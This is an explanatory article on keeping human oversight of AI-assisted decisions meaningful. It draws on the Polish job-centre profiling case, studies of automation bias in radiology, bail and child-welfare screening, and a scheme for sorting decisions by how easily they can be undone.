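# Keeping human control over AI-assisted decisions: reversibility classes, delegation modes, disagreement logs and protection for staff who overrule the system

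## What is meaningful human oversight, and why are these four measures proposed?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, watches what the system produces and can step in before the output affects anyone. An override is a person's decision to reject or change what the system recommended or decided. Public offices, hospitals, banks and employers rely on overseers to catch mistakes in benefit claims, diagnoses, loans and hiring. Some overseers hardly ever override anything, either because the system is very good or because they may not be able to use their power in practice. Four measures address the second possibility. An organisation can sort its decisions by how easily it can undo them, state in writing who decides, record disagreements between staff and the system, and protect staff who overrule it.

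### The Polish profiling system

One of the better documented cases is from Poland, where public job centres used a program between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The program applied a fixed scoring formula, so it barely counts as AI, but the people overseeing it had the same task as those overseeing a more advanced system.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how it worked. The formula used 24 questions. The software answered eight of them from data already on file, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A job-centre adviser, called a "client counsellor", answered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from a fixed list of answers that the unemployed person could not see. Each answer had a score, which the software used to calculate two variables,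 "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and assign a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile and were excluded from nearly all the regular programmes. There was no procedure for appealing against a profile, so the main safeguard against a wrong one was the counsellor, who was allowed to change the result.

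Counsellors changed 0.58% of all profiles, or about one in 170, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Many counsellors knew about the option, since 49.3% had used it at least once, but they used it very rarely. The 0.58% figure covers only the early period, and the system ran for about four more years.

The software is part of the explanation. Counsellors could accept the computed profile and move on to the next person, but to change it they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. A warning highlighted in green also reminded them that the system registered every change.

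Counsellors had very little time for each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. According to ministry statistics from December of that year, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 about 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. It is hard to see how anyone working at that speed could form a separate opinion of a person's prospects, let alone defend it in writing.

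In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, also cites insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines on when and how to override in this case. The ministry's handbook did give some guidance. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that it told counsellors they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. This advice was meant for catching applicants who shade the truth, so it would have been of little use to a counsellor who thought the formula had misjudged an honest applicant.

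The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Its source for the Polish case is AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas for a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions. Niklas lists lack of time first among the reasons staff did not override the system, and adds that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. He does not mention a ban. The evidence for fear is therefore stronger than the evidence for a ban, though either would have had much the same effect on a busy counsellor.

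Accuracy probably doesn't explain why the counsellors left the profiles unchanged. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the tool failed basic methodological standards because the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

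The override rate (the share of a system's outputs that people reject or change) also missed much disagreement. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work and offered 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although both came up repeatedly in interviews. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors ticked the nearest available answer, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Their *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to correct it openly, but who worked around it out of sight. Human judgement therefore entered the process where nobody could examine it, and it did not always help the unemployed person.

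### What counts as meaningful

The usual explanation for rare overrides is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists. The Polish case suggests that psychology is only part of the explanation. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) observes that earlier research concentrated on such cognitive limits, and identifies four types of factor that shaped oversight in the Polish job centres: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A counsellor may see that a profile is wrong and still have good reasons not to change it.

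A decision-support system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice, whereas an automated decision takes effect without a person choosing it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a motive to put a person somewhere in the process to avoid those rules. In guidelines quoted by *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), European data protection authorities warn that an organisation cannot escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The consultation also acknowledges that no one has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

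The EDPS offers working definitions, which it says are not a legal interpretation. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person takes an active part that improves the system's decisions, and has the power and position to do so, rather than performing a formality. It is "effective" when the person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable.

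Both definitions mention better decisions, but they are worth keeping separate because they require different evidence. Judging whether oversight is meaningful mainly involves looking at the overseer's time, access to information and authority, while judging whether it is effective requires comparing results with and without her. An overseer with ample time and full authority may still reject correct recommendations.

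What would put an overseer in the right situation? The EDPS draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, which sets out four conditions:

- The overseer has the means to intervene and, where necessary, to override the system.
- The overseer has access to the information needed to understand and evaluate the system's decisions.
- The overseer has agency, which is to say that she is really able to override when an override is appropriate.
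- The overseer has fitting intentions: she wants the decisions to be fair and to respect people's rights.

The EDPS presents all four as necessary, so the lack of any one is enough to defeat the arrangement. Having all four guarantees nothing.

Polish counsellors met the first condition because the software let them change the profile. They did badly on the second because, according to the EDPS, the system displayed its results in a way that made it difficult to judge whether a profile suited the person. The rules gave counsellors agency, but they had much less in practice because they had to type justifications, the ministry could see every change, and they worried about their supervisors.

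Fitting intentions are harder to assess. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the third profile was "a big plus" because "I don't have to take care of them", which left her more time for people she could help. That view is understandable in an overloaded office, but moving someone out of the third profile would have added to her work. Job centres with better placement figures also received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses, and this gave staff a reason to focus on easier cases. These incentives worked against correcting a profile even if staff wished the unemployed no harm.

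### The four measures

The four conditions describe what an overseer needs, and the four measures are ways an organisation can help provide it. Each measure responds to something that went wrong in Poland.

The first measure is to sort decisions into reversibility classes, which are groups of decisions that people can undo to a similar degree, at similar cost and within a similar time. Polish job centres gave every case the same few minutes, although the profiles differed greatly in their consequences. Counsellors saw some people in the third profile as rarely as twice a year, so a mistake there could easily have gone uncorrected for months. A job centre that sorted its decisions this way might have approved most profiles quickly and used its limited time to recheck cases in the third.

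The next measure is the delegation mode, a written statement of whether the system or a person decides, and what happens if the person does nothing. The Polish ministry never settled this. It presented the tool as advice and gave staff the final say, but it also wanted job centres to decide in a more standardised way. As a result, the computer was the ultimate decision-maker in many areas and one part of a broader assessment in others, according to AlgorithmWatch. With a clear delegation mode, counsellors would have known whether they were supposed to form their own view, and on what grounds they should depart from the score.

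A disagreement log records each case in which a person and the system reached different conclusions, with the reason and the later outcome. The Polish system is an awkward example because it already had a partial log. The software stored every changed profile with the counsellor's justification, and the ministry read at least some of these records, since Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list among their sources a 2014 ministry report on the reasons for changing profiles. The record missed counsellors who steered the answers instead of changing the result, and it helped to discourage staff from overriding the system at all. If staff expect a log to count against them, they will keep their disagreements out of it and nobody can learn from it.

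That is why the fourth measure protects staff who overrule the system. It aims to prevent adverse treatment (dismissal, discipline, a worse appraisal or any other penalty from an employer) for an override made in good faith. In Poland, it would have addressed staff's fear of supervisors and any prohibitions managers had imposed. The EDPS states the general principle that overseers can exercise agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences from their own organisation. Overseers also face pressures other than fear. In Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, management targets pushed staff to prioritise volume.

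None of the four measures would have added counsellors or lengthened the interview. The EDPS treats sufficient time and proper training as separate requirements, and the Polish record contains no evidence that an organisation could do without them. A reversibility class can direct staff to the right cases, but only if they have time to review them.

The four measures appear together in *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a 2026 article by the journalist David Rice for the human resources trade site People Managing People. Rice argues that companies have found it easy to name an executive who is accountable for AI but have seldom checked whether anyone uses the authority that comes with the title. As a simple test, he suggests choosing three workflows in which AI shapes an important decision, counting the documented overrides from the past six months, and reading what happened after each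 one. He thinks a count of zero most likely means either that no one found a reason to disagree in that time or that the authority exists formally but not in practice.

Rice's summary at the top of the article names all four measures, but only the first three appear among the four steps the article recommends. The fourth step is a scheduled review of how decisions should be divided between the system and people. Rice discusses protection for staff in his section on Poland, where he concludes that what happens to a person who overrides the system determines whether anyone else will.

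The separate ideas are also older than the article. For reversibility, Rice himself points to Amazon's distinction between one-way doors, which are decisions a company cannot easily take back, and two-way doors, which are decisions it can. Managers have long used charts of decision rights to show who is responsible for what, and Polish job centres were recording overrides in 2014. Rice adds the combination, which he offers as practical advice. He reports no organisation that has adopted all four measures and no trial of them as a package. Other combinations are possible. The EDPS recommends, among other things, regular external audits, a second reviewer for critical decisions and a channel through which the people affected can report errors.

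The EDPS also warns that human oversight cannot by itself make up for a defective system. More overrides would have helped some unemployed Poles but would not have fixed the formula. It took outsiders to end its use. Campaigners went to court to obtain the scoring rules, the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Court. According to AlgorithmWatch, the court ruled against it in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

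## Do people who can overrule an AI system correct its mistakes?

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. The Polish counsellors probably failed mostly in the first way. If an organisation urges its staff to override more often, they should let fewer mistakes through, but they will probably also overturn more correct outputs.

Suppose a system gets 90 cases out of 100 right, and an overseer corrects five of its ten mistakes. If she also overturns six of the 90 correct outputs, 89 cases end up right, one fewer than without her. More generally, let p be the share of outputs that are correct, c the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and r the share of correct outputs that she overturns. She raises accuracy only if (1 − p)c is greater than pr. This means c has to be more than nine times r when p is 0.9, and more than 99 times r when p is 0.99.

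This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. A missed cancer, for example, usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. The calculation still explains how an overseer who was useful alongside a mediocre system could do harm alongside a good one.

### Accepting wrong outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. The radiologists believed that a new AI product suggested a grade for each scan, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

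Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those scans wrong.

These percentages do not transfer directly to a hospital. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, a high rate for a product in clinical use. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with unaided ones. Some of the twelve scans may have been hard, and the experiment cannot show how many the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion.

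A pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in print by August 2026, includes that comparison and uses a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed a set of cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI tool, which marked suspicious regions and scored them. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers also looked at these scans slightly less closely when they used the tool.

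The tool's false alarms did much less harm. In the 14 cases where it marked a healthy scan as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% when they worked alone. On one normal scan, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without help, but only two did after the tool marked three regions with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, perhaps because such low scores were reassuring. The sample is small, and 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see. Still, it makes sense that false alarms did less harm than missed cancers, because a reader can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer.

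Experience seems to protect people from following an AI's mistakes more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans, in which the AI sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated such cases as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

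### Rejecting right outputs

Doctors can also ignore good advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, in August 2019 for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). Each clinician read descriptions of 17 patients with depression and chose an antidepressant for each. Five specialists had scored 24 possible drugs for every patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The clinicians had no help with five of the patients. For the other twelve, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, and two out of three recommendations were correct.

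The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without help and 0.356 with the recommendations, so the advice made almost no difference overall. Someone who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667. Correct recommendations raised the clinicians' score to 0.384, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299, which was a significant drop. The clinicians therefore missed most of the benefit of the correct recommendations while still being misled by some of the incorrect ones.

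Explanations did not solve the problem. The lowest score, 0.262, occurred when a wrong recommendation came with four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations 5% of the time and made less accurate choices than those with no familiarity, who followed them 34% of the time.

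The study's design may have contributed to this distrust. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn from experience that the advice was usually good. In a clinic, they would use the same system every day and could learn this.

The best field evidence on people rejecting correct outputs comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. Judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's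 summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A lenient judge releases more risky people and will see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of a hypothetical rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Being more lenient than the algorithm's designers would not help or hurt her in this comparison. She would beat the rule only if she was better at telling which defendants were risky.

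Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the misconduct rates observed under different judges to estimate the missing rates. The results depend on this extrapolation, although they were similar under several versions of it.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The judges had the authority to overrule that Polish counsellors lacked in practice, but about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they used it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

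The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar records, so their override rate would not have identified them. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges placed more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the others placed more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events, detaining more people who posed little risk after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. To learn which overseers to trust, an organisation would have to measure the results of each person's overrides.

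The study (Angelova and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) covers one city and a simple points-based score. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges with more time and more contact with defendants might do better. The law there also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could define a good decision. Many overseers have several legitimate aims, which makes it much harder to tell when their overrides are mistakes.

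Judges may also follow recommendations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some bail cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She argues that judges follow it because it shields them from blame if a released defendant later does something wrong.

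### When overseers do catch mistakes

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania. Call screeners in Allegheny County decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned a family's records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool sometimes treated parts of a record as zero and displayed the wrong score, and nobody discovered the fault for some time.

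De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015, before the tool arrived, to December 2017. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The screeners' suspicions were often justified, as social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

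The screeners were less successful at overruling scores that were too high. The tool labelled its highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, which shows some ability to spot the errors. They rejected about a third of the labels overall, so requiring approval need not stop people from overriding the tool.

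The screeners may have done so much better than most of the bail judges because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, they could still hear the call and look up the original records. They therefore often had correct information where the tool had zeros, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. This gave them an unusually good chance to correct the tool. A screener can notice that a family with a long history has a suspiciously low score, but it would be harder to notice a bad prediction made from accurate data, and the study did not test that. The researchers also could not vary the conditions one by one, so these explanations are their best guess.

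### Overseers with biases of their own

Even an overseer who thinks carefully about each case may be pursuing the wrong goal. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight prevents discrimination and published the full results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The team had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money, then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality as inputs, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models excluded both inputs.

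Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of these applicants for a job or a loan. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that 460 of them decided alone, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 received advice from a generic model. The instructions warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

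The warning made little difference. The professionals taking part were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and the generic model pushed their choices against women and Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because participants overrode it in favour of the applicants they already preferred. The experiment used artificial tasks and small payments, and lacked checks that a real employer might add. But in interviews, participants said they would generally put the company's interests ahead of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

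The Centre concludes that organisations should stop relying on the individual reviewer and monitor the outcomes of the whole arrangement, including the people. That seems right, because testing only the model would have missed the nationality bias that participants added to the fair model's advice.

### The average result, and newer systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared their performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

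People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the collection shows this by using the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works best where the system is weakest compared with people,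 which is also where organisations have the least reason to use it.

Most of these experiments used older systems that classify or predict. Language models also write, argue and explain, which might change the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the studies tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small.

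Two findings of the 2026 analysis differ from those of the 2024 one. Explanations, which made no significant difference in 2024, were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Combinations also did better when people and AI divided the work. The researchers call these analyses exploratory because studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

The 2026 average is weak evidence about the newest models. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Better models should make mistakes less often, so by the arithmetic above, an overseer would have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, confident language could make people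 more likely to accept a wrong answer, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. People in the older experiments also judged one output at a time, which is different from approving a long series of actions by an AI agent (a system that acts through tools, for example by running code).

The importance of independent information probably does carry over to language models. The Allegheny screeners could check the score against the call and the records. Someone who asks a model to summarise a file and then reads only the summary has no way of catching its mistakes, however good her judgement is.

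### Losing the skill to disagree

Overseers also change over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough. Operators are left with the rest, which tends to be the hardest. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, although people are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong.

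Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An operator who steps in only during emergencies needs more skill than one who does the job every day, but will usually have less. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same doubt about the Allegheny screeners, since nobody knows whether people hired after the tool was introduced would catch its errors as well as those who had worked without it.

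The most discussed recent evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

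A fall of six percentage points within a few months is large. But the researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. The researchers also could not tell whether doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention. Doctors used to a machine that highlights growths may look less carefully when it is off, and might recover quickly if they worked without it for a while.

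There is less long-term evidence for language models. Vaccaro and colleagues state that the results they gathered in 2026 do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The concern about skills is greatest for people early in their careers. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to grade a scan correctly when the suggested grade was wrong, and they presumably gained that experience by reading scans themselves.

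### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they share two defects. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. The second is that promising that a person will catch the errors makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the proposal before the agency went ahead.

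Poland fits this account well, but it is one case. Experiments on radiologists or judges cannot show whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, because that is a political question.

One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the Allegheny results to argue against full automation, because faults like Allegheny's can happen anywhere and the screeners there limited the damage. The bail study only partly supports this reply, because only a small minority of the judges improved on the algorithm.

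Others defend oversight for reasons besides accuracy. A person can listen to someone's circumstances and answer for the decision afterwards. Green could accept the first point and still worry about the second, because an overseer with no real control may have to answer for a system that someone else chose. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Albright's findings on judges suggest that people can also shift blame onto the recommendation, and shifting blame both ways may leave nobody responsible.

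Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes the more practical approach of testing human oversight, including whether feedback improves it, and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. This accepts much of Green's case but still leaves a role for overseers. An organisation whose overseers fail the test then has a hard choice between letting the system decide alone, an option the bail results might support, and not using the system, which would have been better in Poland.

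## How can decisions be sorted by how easily they can be undone?

Human overseers miss some errors and introduce others, so an organisation has good reason to use them only for decisions worth checking. One way to identify these is to ask what would happen if a decision were wrong and whether anyone could still correct it.

The best-known version comes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. His letter to shareholders for 2015, quoted in The Washington Post's *Why Jeff Bezos says Amazon is the best place in the world* (2016), separated "Type 1" decisions, or one-way doors, which are consequential and hard or impossible to reverse, from "Type 2" decisions, or two-way doors, which a company can take back. He argued that companies should make Type 1 decisions slowly and after much consultation, and Type 2 decisions much faster. In a passage that the business blog Farnam Street reproduces, he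 added that most decisions are Type 2. He worried that large companies use the slow process for everything and become timid and less inventive.

In his next letter, Bezos suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. He argued that waiting for 90% usually takes too long, and that being wrong may do less harm than people expect if they are good at correcting mistakes.

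Bezos was writing about a company's own business choices. If Amazon launches a bad product, it bears the loss and will probably see it in the sales figures, whereas a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, and the claimant bears the loss. A more recent Amazon shareholder letter describes a two-way door as a decision that people can reverse with few or no consequences. This test is stricter than asking only whether a decision can be changed, and many decisions in public offices and hospitals would fail it.

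### Why it can pay to wait

Someone who takes an irreversible step can no longer act on anything they learn afterwards. Economists call the value of keeping the chance to do so "option value". In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this argument to building on wild land, which nobody can restore if it later turns out to have been worth more untouched.

In a made-up example, an AI system recommends that a company drop one of its suppliers. There is a 60% chance that the advice is right, in which case dropping the supplier gains the company £60,000, and a 40% chance that it is wrong, in which case dropping the supplier loses the company £50,000. Acting today therefore gains £16,000 on average. An audit next month will show whether the advice is right, and waiting for it costs £5,000. Waiting raises the average gain to £31,000 (60% of £60,000, minus £5,000), because the company will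 then drop the supplier only if the advice is right.

Now suppose the advice is just as accurate, but the supplier would take the company back next month for a fee of £5,000, and the company would lose nothing else in the meantime. Acting today is then worth £34,000 on average (60% of £60,000, minus 40% of £5,000), so the company has no reason to wait.

Waiting helps only if new information will arrive and someone will use it. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital delays treatment for a fast-moving infection until another test comes back, the patient may die.

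### Four questions about each outcome

To sort its decisions, an organisation needs to know more than whether someone can change a record. It can ask four questions.

The most obvious question is whether anyone can undo the act at all. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, includes this among the risks that organisations should assess before they use AI agents. It contrasts scheduling meetings, which an agent can easily reschedule, with emailing people outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a sale or a contract does.

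How soon someone would notice a mistake also matters. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for a second scan, the mistake becomes clear within days or weeks. If the radiologist clears a scan that shows a cancer, nobody may notice until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening, which may be two or three years away.

Reversing a decision can take far more effort from the person affected than from the office that made it. An official can restore a payment with a few keystrokes, but the claimant may have spent weeks on the phone to get that far. An office that considers only its own effort will think its decisions are much easier to undo than the people affected do.

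The last criterion is the harm that remains after a decision is corrected. Back payments do not reverse an eviction, and an apology does not give a rejected applicant a job that someone else has taken.

The possible outcomes of one decision often differ in how easily they can be undone, so it makes more sense to classify outcomes than decisions. An employer who interviews a weak candidate wastes an hour, but rejecting a strong candidate can deprive that person of a job, and the employer is unlikely to learn of the mistake. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, keeps a human checkpoint at shortlisting as well as at the final choice. This makes sense because most applicants leave the process at the earlier stages.

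### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple formula combines these answers. Let p be the share of cases in which the system makes a mistake, c the harm that a mistake does each day, T the number of days until someone has noticed and reversed it, and L the lasting harm, including the cost of the reversal. The expected loss per case is:

**p(cT + L)**

In an example with invented figures, a benefits office uses a system to reduce payments when claimants' income rises, and 2% of the reductions are mistakes. Each mistake costs the claimant £20 a day for ten days. For a claimant with savings, the lasting harm is £50, mostly bank charges and wasted time. A claimant who is behind on the rent could lose their home, and the office estimates the average lasting harm for this group at £5,000.

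The expected loss is £5 for each claimant with savings (2% of £250) and £104 for each claimant behind on rent (2% of £5,200). If a review costs £6 and catches half of the mistakes, it saves an average of £2.50 per claimant with savings, which is less than it costs, and £52 per claimant behind on rent. The office should therefore review reductions for people behind on rent before they take effect, and let reductions for people with savings take effect without review.

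This overstates the benefit of the review, because reviewers also overturn correct outputs. Suppose they cancel 1% of the correct reductions, and each mistake costs £250. The added loss is about £2.45 per case, which offsets nearly all of the £2.50 that the review saved among people with savings but makes little difference to the £52.

Measures other than a review can also reduce the expected loss. If the office found its mistakes in two days instead of ten, the expected loss for a claimant with savings would fall from £5 to £1.80, a bigger improvement than the review offers. For a claimant behind on rent, it would fall only from £104 to about £101, because nearly all of the loss is lasting harm. Preventing that harm would help these claimants more, for example through an emergency payment that covers the rent while they contest the reduction. If this cut their lasting harm to £50, their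 expected loss would be £5, although the office would also have to count the cost of the payments.

Few offices know L precisely, and many people would object to putting a price on a home. An office can instead calculate how large L must be for a review to pay for itself, which is £400 with these figures. Staff can often tell whether a mistake would do more lasting damage than that, even if they could not agree on an exact amount.

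The error rate matters as much as the harm. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk, and treats reversibility as one part of risk. A decision is ambiguous when the data do not clearly determine the answer, so ambiguity is a rough guide to the error rate. The briefing argues that a company can automate some high-stakes decisions if the right answer is clear and it has good safeguards. For example, the telecoms company One NZ decided that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and used this rule to work out which customer interactions it could automate. The briefing draws on 30 interviews at nine companies, which show how executives approach the problem but do not test whether the method leads to better decisions.

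### Three classes and their treatment

Three reversibility classes are probably enough for most organisations. The examples below are illustrations, and local circumstances could move any of them.

| | Easy to undo | Costly to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring** | Inviting a weak candidate to an interview | Rejecting an applicant while the job is open | Rejecting an applicant just before someone else takes the job |
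| **Benefits** | Asking a claimant for a missing document | Reducing a payment to someone with savings | Stopping payments to someone behind on rent |
| **Medicine** | Recalling a healthy person for a second scan | Changing the dose of a drug with mild side effects | Removing an organ, or clearing a scan that shows a cancer |
| **Software** | Editing a file that has a saved history | Releasing a new version to customers | Deleting data that has no backup |
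| **Usual treatment** | Release at once and check a sample | Delay, staged release or recoverable deletion | Approval by a person beforehand |

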